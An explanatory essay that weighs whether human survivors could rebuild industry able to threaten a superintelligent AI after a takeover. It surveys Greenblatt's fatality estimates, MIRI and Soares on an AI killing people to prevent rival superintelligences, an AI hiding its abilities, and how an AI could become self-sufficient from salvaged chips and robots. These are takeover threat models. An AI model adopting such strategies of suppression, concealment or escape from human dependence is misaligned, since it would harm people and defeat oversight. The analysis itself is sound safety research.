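# Could a rebuilt human industry threaten a superintelligent AI already in control?

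## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field, including engineering and strategy. In September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the experts' worries into people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of the AI itself. The question here concerns the second worry, at a stage when an AI with its own goals already runs the world and some humans are still alive. Could they or their descendants rebuild enough industry to endanger it?

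This situation has never occurred, so there is no direct evidence. There are only arguments, a few models, some forecasts, and historical comparisons that are loose at best.

### Takeover and the incumbent AI

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power without paying humans for it in deals that the AIs then largely keep. An AI is misaligned in this sense if it acts flagrantly against its developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls it. Here, "incumbent AI" means the AI that holds power afterwards, whether it is one system or many that coordinate.

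The usual standard for how strong an AI must be to take control is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a higher standard, requiring the AI to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Bostrom calls the kind of world order that might result a singleton. In the definition that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, a singleton has a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy.

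If the incumbent is a singleton, or meets the stricter 2023 definition, then by definition rebuilt human industry cannot threaten it. But an AI might beat every army on Earth in one year and still be unable to defeat what a human industry could field fifty years later. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the advantage depends on the situation. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require a position that no existing or future attack can break. Greenblatt also allows for an AI that carries out a takeover, falls short of total dominance and still has something to fear from humans. So "incumbent AI" should mean only that the AI holds effectively all power now, which leaves open whether it could keep that power against a rebuilt humanity.

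### The argument for suppression

One line of reasoning leads from the existence of survivors to permanent defeat:

1. Some humans survive the takeover, and in time they can rebuild industry and technology.
2. A rebuilt human industry could threaten the incumbent AI.
3. The incumbent, which has reason to keep its power, therefore suppresses the rebuilding, by anything from surveillance to killing.
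4. So humanity cannot recover from a takeover as it could from a pandemic or a war.

The contrast in step 4 is fair. Epidemics burn out and fallout decays, so survivors can rebuild industry without deliberate opposition. But after an AI takeover, the AI is still there and still has its goals.

The question is whether step 2 is true. This report assumes step 1 for the sake of argument, although it is not trivial. Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because an AI with some reason to fear humans must also judge that the benefits of suppressing them outweigh the drawbacks.

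If step 2 were false, humans might rebuild their farms and factories without interference. But people who cannot threaten the AI cannot take the world back from it, so they would recover a way of life but not control of their future. Greenblatt similarly says that even if humans survive a takeover, they are left disempowered, and the future is probably much less good. As far as control goes, then, step 4 looks true whether or not step 2 is, except in the case where humans are dangerous and the AI fails to stop them. Step 2 therefore matters only for that exception and for how the AI has reason to treat the survivors.

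### Which humans, and how much of a threat

"Surviving humans" covers very different situations. In the mildest, the takeover leaves industry intact, and billions of people still run the power stations, chip factories and shipyards, having lost only the power to decide what these are used for. A more violent takeover might leave partial industry, with a working grid and machine shops in some regions but no supply chain for anything complicated. Or it might leave only scattered survivors, such as herders, islanders, forest peoples and perhaps some refugees with a few books. People in the first situation would have little to rebuild, while those in the last would have to repeat centuries of development, though with the advantage of knowing that it can be done.

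These starting points are linked to how capable the AI is. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost no one, and expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, since weaker AIs would find it harder to ensure victory without killing. If that is right, scattered survivors may face an AI that needed mass killing to win, while people with their industry intact may face one capable enough to win without it. The strongest humans facing the weakest AI should therefore not be treated as the typical case, though it is possible. Greenblatt also notes that an AI might spare people because human allies are useful to it during a transitional period, and such an AI would not yet have secured everything it needs.

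A threat can also be more or less serious. The most serious is replacement, in which humans end the AI's control by destroying it or by building something that outcompetes it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes about the second route, human attempts to build a competing superintelligence. Humans might instead wreck hardware, power supplies or factories that the AI cannot quickly repair or replace, but leave it in control. Or they might only delay its projects temporarily, without lasting harm.

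Evidence that humans could pose a lower grade of threat doesn't show that they could pose a higher one. Saboteurs who can cut a power line can delay an AI, but they may not be able to replace it. The AI would also have more reason to act against a higher grade of threat. It would presumably go to great lengths to avoid being replaced, but might do nothing about a week's delay.

### The survivors in the forecasting tournament

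The question grew out of an older dispute about whether AI could kill literally everyone. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and debated them. Some were experts on these risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report, found that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

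Hadshar, writing with the Institute, sets out the forecasts on AI. The tournament counted it as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humans died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. These were the median estimates for the period to 2100:

| Cause and outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI, catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI, extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
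| Nuclear weapons, catastrophe | 4% | not given |
| Nuclear weapons, extinction | 0.074% | not given |

Both groups evidently expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the superforecasters expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, against one in fifty-four nuclear catastrophes. So even the people who put the overall risk very low thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to lead to extinction.

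The teams also gave their reasons. One called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". On this argument, an AI would have to find people in enormous numbers of remote places, which would take a great many resources and a deliberate focus on extinction. Another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that there are about ten thousand uncontacted people, who need nothing from the wider civilisation. One team argued that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. Some forecasters replied that advanced AI could develop ways of killing that nobody has yet thought of. A RAND researcher has since concluded in Scientific American that wiping out humanity would be very hard for an AI, but possible.

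The survivors argument concerns motive as well as difficulty. One team reasoned that an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would be unlikely to see remote populations as a threat. Another argued that only a subset of humanity would be the AI's rivals. On this view, it would have no incentive to hunt down people who live tribal lives in Papua New Guinea, just as it would not exterminate the world's raccoons, which pose little or no danger to it.

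The comparison between remote peoples and raccoons is weaker than it looks, because the ancestors of every engineer alive once lived much as those peoples do, while raccoons have never developed industry. The forecasters described how dangerous such people are today, not how dangerous their descendants might become. Their question ended in 2100, so they didn't have to consider the difference. A group of survivors would have counted simply as survivors, even if it went on to develop electronics after three centuries.

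*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the reference site AISafety.info, accepts much of the forecasters' argument. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places and could survive a nuclear or biological strike. The AI might not go out of its way to target them, because they would pose no threat, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization". That condition is step 2 of the argument for suppression, and the article doesn't defend it. It may well be true, but it would give the AI a reason to monitor the survivors for as long as they live, even if it otherwise left them alone.

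The forecasts are little help in deciding who is right, and I would not rely on anyone's percentages here. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction on the assumption that AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% when the end date moved from 2100 to 2200, and the experts' from 6% to 7%, but an extra century could matter for many reasons besides rebuilding. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. It also reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

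The threshold of 5,000 people is also a problem because 6,000 herders living under an AI's permanent rule would count as survival. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, came closer to the subject of step 4 by counting unrecoverable collapse alongside extinction. Its 22 participants disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

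### Death as a by-product of industrial growth

Remote people might die even if the forecasters are right that they would never threaten the incumbent. AISafety.info's main reply to the survivors argument is that a superintelligence in uncontested control could grow its industrial base exponentially, doubling it much faster than any human economy has doubled, until it ran into limits such as the amount of matter and energy in the solar system. Along the way it might cover the Earth's surface with factories and data centres and scorch it with waste heat, cool the planet to make computing more efficient, or take it apart for raw materials. Living in the Sahara protects people well from a pandemic but would not protect them from any of these.

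Some of the tournament's forecasters had the same thought. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen content of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, with no concern for what breathes it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI could burn the biosphere as fuel. By his recollection of a calculation he says he has not redone in years, burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. Even if the figure is right, ten days of sunlight is a small gain, worth taking only if the AI is in a great hurry. Soares thinks it would be, because starting sooner would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

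The abundance of resources in space gives an AI no reason to spare the Earth unless it cares at least slightly about what lives there. One tournament team asked why an AI would confine itself to this planet's resources when space holds far more. It would not have to, but an AI that can mine asteroids can also mine the Earth, and probably sooner.

Greenblatt estimates these risks in notes he describes as low-effort, on a topic he calls very speculative. He guesses that, given a takeover, about half of all living people die in expectation and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. Of that 25%, he attributes 15 percentage points to industrial growth, about 4 to an active wish to kill humans, and roughly 5 to killing during the takeover or to hold on to power afterward. Only the last category depends on humans being dangerous, and survivors who rebuild are just one part of it. On these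 guesses, proving that human industry could never threaten the AI in control would remove only a small share of the danger.

Greenblatt argues that an AI could spare people from its industrial growth while giving up very little. Keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have one, either on its own or because other powerful beings gave it an incentive. One commenter on the notes would go no higher than 10–15%. Neither figure has much evidence behind it. An AI with a slight preference for human survival also might not leave people a world in which they could rebuild. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans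 and keep its humans in a shelter.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the AI would lose from the lowest grade of threat, which is delay. If a year's delay would reduce what it stands to gain by less than a billionth, humans who can only delay it give it very little reason to act against them. An impatient AI is the exception, because even a month's delay might be a large loss to it.

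## The view that humans stay dangerous because they could build a second superintelligence

A second superintelligence might take everything the incumbent has, which would be much worse for the incumbent than a delay. If Greenblatt's estimate of the loss from a year's delay is right, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is, in expectation, more than a thousand times as bad as that delay. Nobody knows the real probability, but an AI that reasons this way would take the human survivors seriously even if it expected them to fail.

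Soares argues for this view in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a short post from 2023. He grants that humanity alone might have no hope against a superintelligence, but argues that people who have built one can build another if nobody stops them, and that the next one "could in principle be a problem". The first superintelligence could protect itself by making all its infrastructure robust against whatever humans come up with, but Soares thinks it would be easier to take the humans apart and use the materials.

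Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, uses the same argument. In a 2023 TED talk, he said that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from making competitors. Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) summarises an October 2025 interview in which he said humans could make trouble for an AI by using nuclear weapons or building a rival. ForkLog reports that on the *Hard Fork* podcast he also described an AI killing people to prevent competing systems. MIRI's 2025 institutional statement, *The Problem*, argues that humans could threaten a superintelligence at least by building a second one with different goals. MIRI thinks the first would probably get rid of all its rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so.

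None of them rests the case for extinction on this argument. Soares calls the conclusion "overdetermined", since he thinks an indifferent AI would kill people for resources anyway. MIRI says a superintelligence may be "too powerful to view humans as threats" but expects it to wipe them out anyway, as a side effect of what it builds. The AI's motives for killing people are covered in the printed book rather than on its website. *Its Favorite Things*, the online resource for the fifth chapter, focuses instead on why humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and why an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

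Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI do not say how long humans would stay dangerous, and their arguments about resources do not show that humans are dangerous. Soares writes of a humanity that has "just finished" producing a superintelligence, which fits the first months after a takeover much better than a time two centuries later. His argument and MIRI's do not depend on the stronger claim that humans stay dangerous for as long as they exist.

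### Why a rival differs from an army

Soares and Yudkowsky do not think people could win a war against a superintelligence. According to Lawfare's review of their book, they compare such a war to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern military. To illustrate that numbers would not help much, Soares remarks in a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), that a million squirrels can't beat a human at chess, although together they have much more brain mass.

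But people, unlike squirrels, can write a chess program. Someone who would lose every game to Stockfish, the top chess program, can have another program play instead, and their own skill won't affect the quality of its moves. Similarly, the survivors would only have to start a process that might match the incumbent AI in intelligence, weapons and factories, even if they could not match it themselves.

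On this view, the incumbent AI has reason to fear the humans with the skills and equipment to build a rival superintelligence. A few hundred engineers could be enough, while a billion farmers without computers would pose no threat of this kind. An opponent can gauge an army's strength by counting soldiers and arms factories, but those counts would not measure this danger.

In the chess comparison, a second program that takes over after its side has lost the queen will probably lose unless it is much stronger than its opponent. A human-built rival would start in a worse position, because the incumbent already holds effectively all the power in the world.

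Even if a second superintelligence defeated the first, the human survivors might gain nothing. MIRI argues that people who build a superintelligence with anything like present methods would not control it, and that learning to give one good goals could take several generations of researchers. On that view, the second superintelligence would probably be as bad for the survivors as the first.

The superintelligence in control could hardly rely on humans to refrain from building a second one. By assumption, they have already built one misaligned superintelligence, and people living under its rule would have less to lose than their predecessors did. Some might also believe, rightly or wrongly, that they had solved alignment this time.

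The rival might not fight, either. One commenter on Soares's post points out that several AIs could agree to divide the universe between them unless their preferences were diametrically opposed. The incumbent would be better off with such a deal than with defeat, but it would lose far more by giving up even one per cent of its resources than by being delayed a year.

### What would have to be true

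Soares gives the argument one paragraph and a footnote, and MIRI gives it three sentences, so a reader has to fill in most of the reasoning. It seems to need four premises:

1. The knowledge of how to build advanced AI survives, or people can rediscover it.
2. Survivors can salvage or rebuild enough chips and electricity.
3. Once the new system is running, it can improve itself quickly.
4. It can overtake the incumbent, or seriously hurt it, before the incumbent finds and stops it.

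The knowledge is probably the easiest part of building a second superintelligence. Soares says on The Great Simplification podcast that engineers write a procedure that repeatedly adjusts something like a trillion numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands why the result works. Survivors could follow such a recipe without a theory of intelligence. If industry is intact, many people already know the recipe. After a more violent takeover, it would probably survive in some people's memories and on some hard drives, but the knowledge of how to make advanced chips might not. Nate Hagens, the podcast's host, observes that no single human could design and build a rocket, because each member of the group knows only a small component. Chip-making knowledge is divided in the same way, so a region that lost a few groups of specialists could lose the ability to make chips.

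Scattered survivors would probably forget both within a few generations, except for what their books preserved, but they could learn it all again. In another interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares notes that humanity started out naked on the savannah and later built chip factories. That took hundreds of thousands of years the first time, and nobody can confidently estimate how much faster a second attempt would be.

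Chips and power are harder to come by. Soares says that training a modern system takes a data centre large enough to see from space, as much electricity as a city, and about a year. Only people whose industry had survived could supply all that soon, and even they might not get the chance, because the incumbent itself runs on advanced chips and would probably secure the big data centres before anything else. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to build its own infrastructure, where humans can't switch it off. It might then no longer need the old data centres, but it would have little reason to leave them working.

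People with only partial industry could salvage processors from offices and games consoles, but they could not make new ones when those failed. Scattered survivors would first have to rebuild mining, chemistry, precision engineering and an electricity grid.

All of this assumes today's methods. Soares says that these are very inefficient compared with the human brain, and that better algorithms exist to be found. A commenter on his post considers an extreme case, in which a machine is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and uses as little power as his brain did, roughly 20 watts. A million such machines would need 20 megawatts, which a small power station could supply, and the electricity would cost something like $1,000 an hour. Survivors who found such an algorithm would need far less industry than existed before the takeover. But they would have few computers for testing their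 ideas, while the incumbent would be searching for the algorithm with most of the world's computers.

The premise that an AI could rapidly improve itself needs more defence than its proponents give it. MIRI argues that an AI's digital design allows quick changes, and that each improvement can speed up the next. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, without studying human games. But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because its rules are exact and the program can play against itself as fast as its hardware allows. An AI inventing new weapons or factories has to wait for physical tests.

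Soares told Clearer Thinking that self-improvement is "not central at all" to his thesis. He finds it plausible, though less so for AIs that are giant messes and understand themselves no better than their makers do. His main argument doesn't need it, because the first superintelligence only has to outdo humans. But the speed of self-improvement is central to whether a second, human-built superintelligence would be a threat, because it would have to outdo the first. If it improved slowly, the first could easily destroy it for years.

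Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about how quickly an AI as general as a human would lead to superintelligence. One expected it to take less than six months. Another listed what would hold back an AI of about human intelligence, including energy, cooling, raw materials, the limits of its robots and competition from other AIs. Each of these would limit the survivors' AI more than it limited the first superintelligence, which could draw on the whole world economy and had no superintelligence opposing it. Survivors with intact industry would have the least severe shortages. Other survivors might build an AI that is smart enough to work out how to improve itself but lacks the hardware to do it.

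### Why computing matters more than other industry

If the only danger from humans is that they could build a second superintelligence, the AI in control only has to prevent AI development, which is a small part of industry. It could forbid advanced chips and large computing sites but allow tractors, antibiotics, railways and hydroelectric dams, which can't produce a rival AI by themselves.

MIRI has described a policy of this kind, which it wants human governments to adopt before anyone builds a superintelligence. Governments would create an "off switch" for advanced AI by identifying the people involved, tracking the hardware, and confining the work to a limited number of monitored and secured places. If they could do this while leaving most of the economy alone, a superintelligence that ruled the planet could presumably do it more thoroughly, though Soares thinks it would find killing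 people easier.

*A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects that MIRI treats elimination as the only possible response to a threat, when people fence out large animals, vaccinate against diseases and sign treaties with adversaries. A ban on advanced computing would be like a fence, though it would still suppress humans. This is a good objection to the inference that a superintelligence would kill humans because they are dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether they are dangerous.

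The less computing a superintelligence needs, the more technology the incumbent would have to ban. With today's methods, it could watch for data centres and tolerate radios, hospital scanners and home computers. If a much more efficient algorithm could run on a few ordinary machines, the survivors' task would be easier, but the incumbent would have to forbid nearly all modern electronics. For a margin of safety, it might also restrict the chemicals, lenses and precision tools that chip-making requires.

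Soares gives a low probability to an outcome in which humanity survives but is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". Another participant in the discussion replied that the AI could avoid imposing even those limits while giving up little. Neither gives a detailed argument. Whether the AI could avoid the limits so easily would depend partly on what else it feared. If it also feared nuclear weapons, as Yudkowsky suggests, it would have to control uranium and plutonium as well as chips, though nuclear weapons alone would be more likely to damage the AI than to lead to its replacement.

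A ban limited to computing would also affect some survivors much more than others. Herders and islanders might not notice it for centuries, but people who had kept their industry would lose the chips that their power grids, hospitals and factories rely on. To keep those systems running, the incumbent would have to allow and supervise some computing, or supply the chips itself.

### How large a lead, and how good a lookout

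The argument is strongest for the first weeks or months after a takeover. Another company might then have a system almost ready, with the engineers, chips and power supply in place, and the AI in control might be only months ahead. Critics reply that the danger lasts only until the AI no longer needs human industry.

Neither Soares nor MIRI says how far ahead the incumbent would be by the time a rival appeared, but judging by MIRI's figures, it would probably be very far ahead. MIRI describes a superintelligence as equivalent to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of science in a week. If survivors with their industry intact took five years to build a rival, the incumbent would have had fifty thousand years of thinking time. If scattered survivors took three centuries, it would have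 had three million years. MIRI warns that experiments take time however fast one thinks, so these are not years of technological progress. Even so, the reasons to expect a new superintelligence to advance quickly are also reasons to expect that the incumbent already has.

A second superintelligence might become as intelligent as the first if progress eventually runs into limits that no machine can pass. It would still have only a few hidden computers, while the first would have the industry of a planet or more. To win, it would need an attack that takes very few resources and is very hard to defend against.

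Survivors would also have to hide the project from the superintelligence in control until they had finished training a rival. When Hagens asked whether AI companies train larger systems out of public view, Soares answered that the money and resources would be hard to hide, given the size of the data centres and the number of chips. Survivors with intact industry would have some cover, since they could disguise the project among ordinary computing sites if the incumbent still allowed any. In a country of herders, the first large power station would be conspicuous. So the people who would need the longest to build a rival would probably also find it hardest to hide.

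One commenter on Soares's post thought that the AI could run several superintelligent police for every human without using much energy compared with what people need to stay alive. Under supervision that close, an attempt to build a rival would hardly get past the first conversation. A human-built rival would have a motive to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do. It would have to deceive another superintelligence, though, and not only humans as in MIRI's scenario. The AI in control might have come to power by the same method and would know what to look for.

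Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans. Like Greenblatt, he took the threat more seriously for weak AIs. Christiano shows no calculation, so his figures are guesses, but he seems right that the danger is small for an AI with a large lead. Soares answered that he doesn't think about the question much, and that he suspects it is easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage than Christiano thinks. If so, a human-built rival could matter for an even shorter period.

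By Christiano's estimates, the risk of losing everything to humans would be no worse for the AI in control than a year's delay. But the risk would be that low only because the AI had taken precautions, which could well include keeping advanced chips away from humans.

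## The view that the danger lasts only until the AI can do without human industry

One commenter on Soares's post doubted that a superintelligence built by the survivors could compete with the first. If AI can improve itself quickly, the commenter argued, a superintelligence is much better than humanity at building the next one. By the time people had built something like the AI that took over, that AI would have built something far better. The AI would worry more about its own successors, since they might not share its goals. The commenter concluded that human rivals matter only in "the period of transition and incomplete dominance of AIs".

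Someone replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. That is true, but it doesn't show that a human-built rival would be a serious problem. The commenter answered that a rival could be serious only if intelligence had a limit not far above the first superintelligence's level, so that the first superintelligence couldn't get far ahead.

Nobody in this exchange disputes that the AI might be in danger at first. The participants disagree about how long after a takeover humans could still remove or seriously damage it. The commenter does not say what ends this period. The usual answer is that it ends when the AI no longer needs people to run its power stations and make its chips.

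### Why a weak AI has more reason to kill

An AI would have most reason to kill people for its own safety during this period. Christiano argued in his reply to Soares that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict with them, especially for a weak AI. Such an AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also have no other way to make sure humans were harmless. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and that the AI's weakness was a more likely cause than indifference.

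Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give guesses of how many people each cause would kill, as well as the chances of extinction already mentioned. Extinction here means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Share of living people killed, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | about 30% |
| A wish to kill humans | 4% | not given |
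| Gaining or keeping power | 5% | about 25% |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

The figures for gaining or keeping power are conditional on industrial growth not having already killed everyone. The causes also overlap, so the columns don't add up exactly.

Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%. He starts from the 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, because the AI is in a great hurry, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to something it cares so little about. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive saves people. He reaches the 25% figure after also allowing for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive and for the possibility that some AIs do not want to expand quickly at all.

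Training might lead an AI to want to kill humans, because humans feature prominently in it. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not keep a goal so specific to the people now alive. He estimates an 8% chance that such a desire would cause many deaths.

An AI gaining or keeping power could cause deaths in several ways. Mass killing might make a takeover more likely to succeed, and failed attempts by other AIs might kill many people. An AI might also take over without total dominance, then exterminate most people because they still posed a slight threat. Only this last source of deaths depends on humans being dangerous after the takeover, and Greenblatt does not estimate it separately. All these sources together account for about a fifth of his extinction risk but about two-fifths of the deaths he expects. The smaller share of extinction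 risk makes sense, because an AI that kills for safety can stop once the remaining people are harmless.

Greenblatt adds that a slight motive to keep people alive would probably do little to prevent these deaths. The AI could lose far more by sparing people who might overthrow it than by sparing people who are merely in the way of its factories. So an AI that would leave the Earth alone once its own position was secure might still kill most of humanity before then.

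In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes, one reader thought that an AI killing people to gain power was by far the most plausible route to human extinction. The reader argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while a patient AI could build up control over time. He pointed to AI 2027, a published scenario in which the AIs kill people at the end, when doing so hardly affects their chances of taking over. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would help an AI any more than killing 30%.

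He later became somewhat more pessimistic about industrial growth, though not about human resistance. He now thinks there is perhaps a 35% chance that rapid industrial growth kills more than half of humanity or does something equally bad to them.

### Why killing everyone early could doom the AI

The reader who expected a virus thought the AI would release it only once there were enough robots, because releasing it earlier would kill the AI's own workforce.

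The research group AI Impacts makes this argument about an AI that kills everyone in a society like today's. People run the power plants and replace the parts that break. GPUs, the processors that AI systems run on, last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the knowledge needed exists only in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and, within a few years, its hardware.

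AI Impacts replies that even if the AI might work out how to do everything itself, it could not be confident of this without trying. Robots with excellent hands would help less than one might think, since most humans have excellent hands and cannot make a chip. People would probably notice if the AI practised first, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force the specialists to cooperate, but there are many of them, scattered around the world.

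The argument is good against a sudden strike by an AI that does not yet hold power. It is weaker after a takeover, because the AI no longer has to hide and can practise chip-making for years with human engineers teaching it. One critic complained that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. Stockpiling chips and spare parts would be one. But until the AI has finished practising, it has a strong reason to keep people alive and their industry running.

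While the AI depends on human industry, some people have power over it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* notes that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity, while humans can live without any. If the AI runs in only a few data centres, it is also exposed to airstrikes, sabotage, shutdown codes and power cuts. Workers who run the grid could shut it down, but this would also cut power to their own hospitals and water pumps. The AI could respond by making threats or rewarding regions that stayed loyal.

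Dependence on human industry would also make it hard for an AI to kill the survivors of a first attack. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Even after society had begun to collapse, the AI would still have to act to kill everyone who was left. Without its own industry, it would have to find people in remote places while its power supply was failing.

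So a weak AI has a reason to kill people and a reason to keep them alive. An AI that humans can still defeat probably also needs them, at least if it took over before robots did most physical work. The survivors may be in the most danger somewhat later, when the AI has enough robots to manage without them but could still lose to them.

### Could one AI rebuild industry from scrap?

The less an AI needs to start with, the sooner it can do without human industry. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it could need very little. He debated this online with a commenter who thought an AI would need human infrastructure for much longer.

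Byrnes had suggested that if a catastrophe brought down the electric grid, an AI could rebuild from a single chip connected to a solar cell and one remotely operated robot. The commenter objected that robots and solar cells depend on modern civilisation and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Unless AIs had automated the economy before they took over, the commenter expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have very little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone.

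To narrow the disagreement, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which all humans die at once, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. It can run another copy of itself for each additional chip and panel it scavenges, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

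Byrnes says solar cells can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades. If the AI could not replace its chips, it would keep them clean and run them well below their rated temperature.

He expected the AI to find spare parts, including decent GPUs in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in data centres. If one robot broke, another could repair it. Students have built clumsy, fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control, and engineers have made impressive mechanical hands from common parts.

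Byrnes granted that the AI would take a long while to run a semiconductor supply chain by itself. But he thought it could use a much simpler one than ours, which companies have designed to be cheap. Today's most advanced chips come from machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns and, Byrnes said, are vastly easier to build, but they work very slowly. An AI with no competitors could make up for that by filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them, which no human company would do. He also noted that brains exist, so it must be possible to grow computing devices from common materials such as plants and oxygen.

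The commenter answered that the plan would fail because generators would break down, the grid would collapse within days, and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. He admitted that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with wires, car batteries and the electronics already attached to the panels.

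The commenter had not realised that the AI in the example ran entirely on solar power, with no connection to the grid. They then agreed that, on that assumption, it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Earlier, they had argued that the first AIs able to transform the world would need more computing power than Byrnes expected, and that automating the economy is the hard part of a takeover. Neither the commenter nor Byrnes calculated how long the rebuilding would take.

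Byrnes's case for long-lasting chips is reasonable, even if AI Impacts is right that chips last five to seven years. An AI with a large stock could run a tenth of its chips at a time and store the rest. If each chip ran for six years and stored chips did not deteriorate, the stock would last sixty years. However, the AI would think more slowly, because only a tenth as many copies could work on the problem at once.

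A harder problem is that the thought experiment leaves out the survivors, who would also want the solar panels and batteries. A small group with crowbars could destroy two robots and a chip. But an AI that weak would hardly count as an incumbent, because it would not hold effectively all power. A real incumbent would probably start with many data centres and thousands of robots, and could defend some of them.

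The threat from scattered survivors depends heavily on how fast the AI could rebuild. If an AI that had destroyed human industry needed 300 years or more to replace it, people could rebuild too, and their descendants might have electricity and machine tools while the AI was still running on salvaged chips. If it needed ten or twenty years, it would finish long before the survivors could build anything dangerous. Byrnes seems closer to the truth about what is possible, since an AI as clever as von Neumann could make thousands of copies of itself before it had built a single new chip. But even he says only that rebuilding would take a long while.

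### How soon AI could be self-sufficient

AIs may not have to start from scrap, because human companies are already trying to automate the work that AI depends on. Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for this automation in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This requires infrastructure as well as software, so AIs that knew how to run a power station would not qualify until they had the robots to do it.

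The AIs would need constant repairs just to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power sources. In the longer run, they would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra said in January 2026 that all this might be possible within five years, and more likely than not would be within ten.

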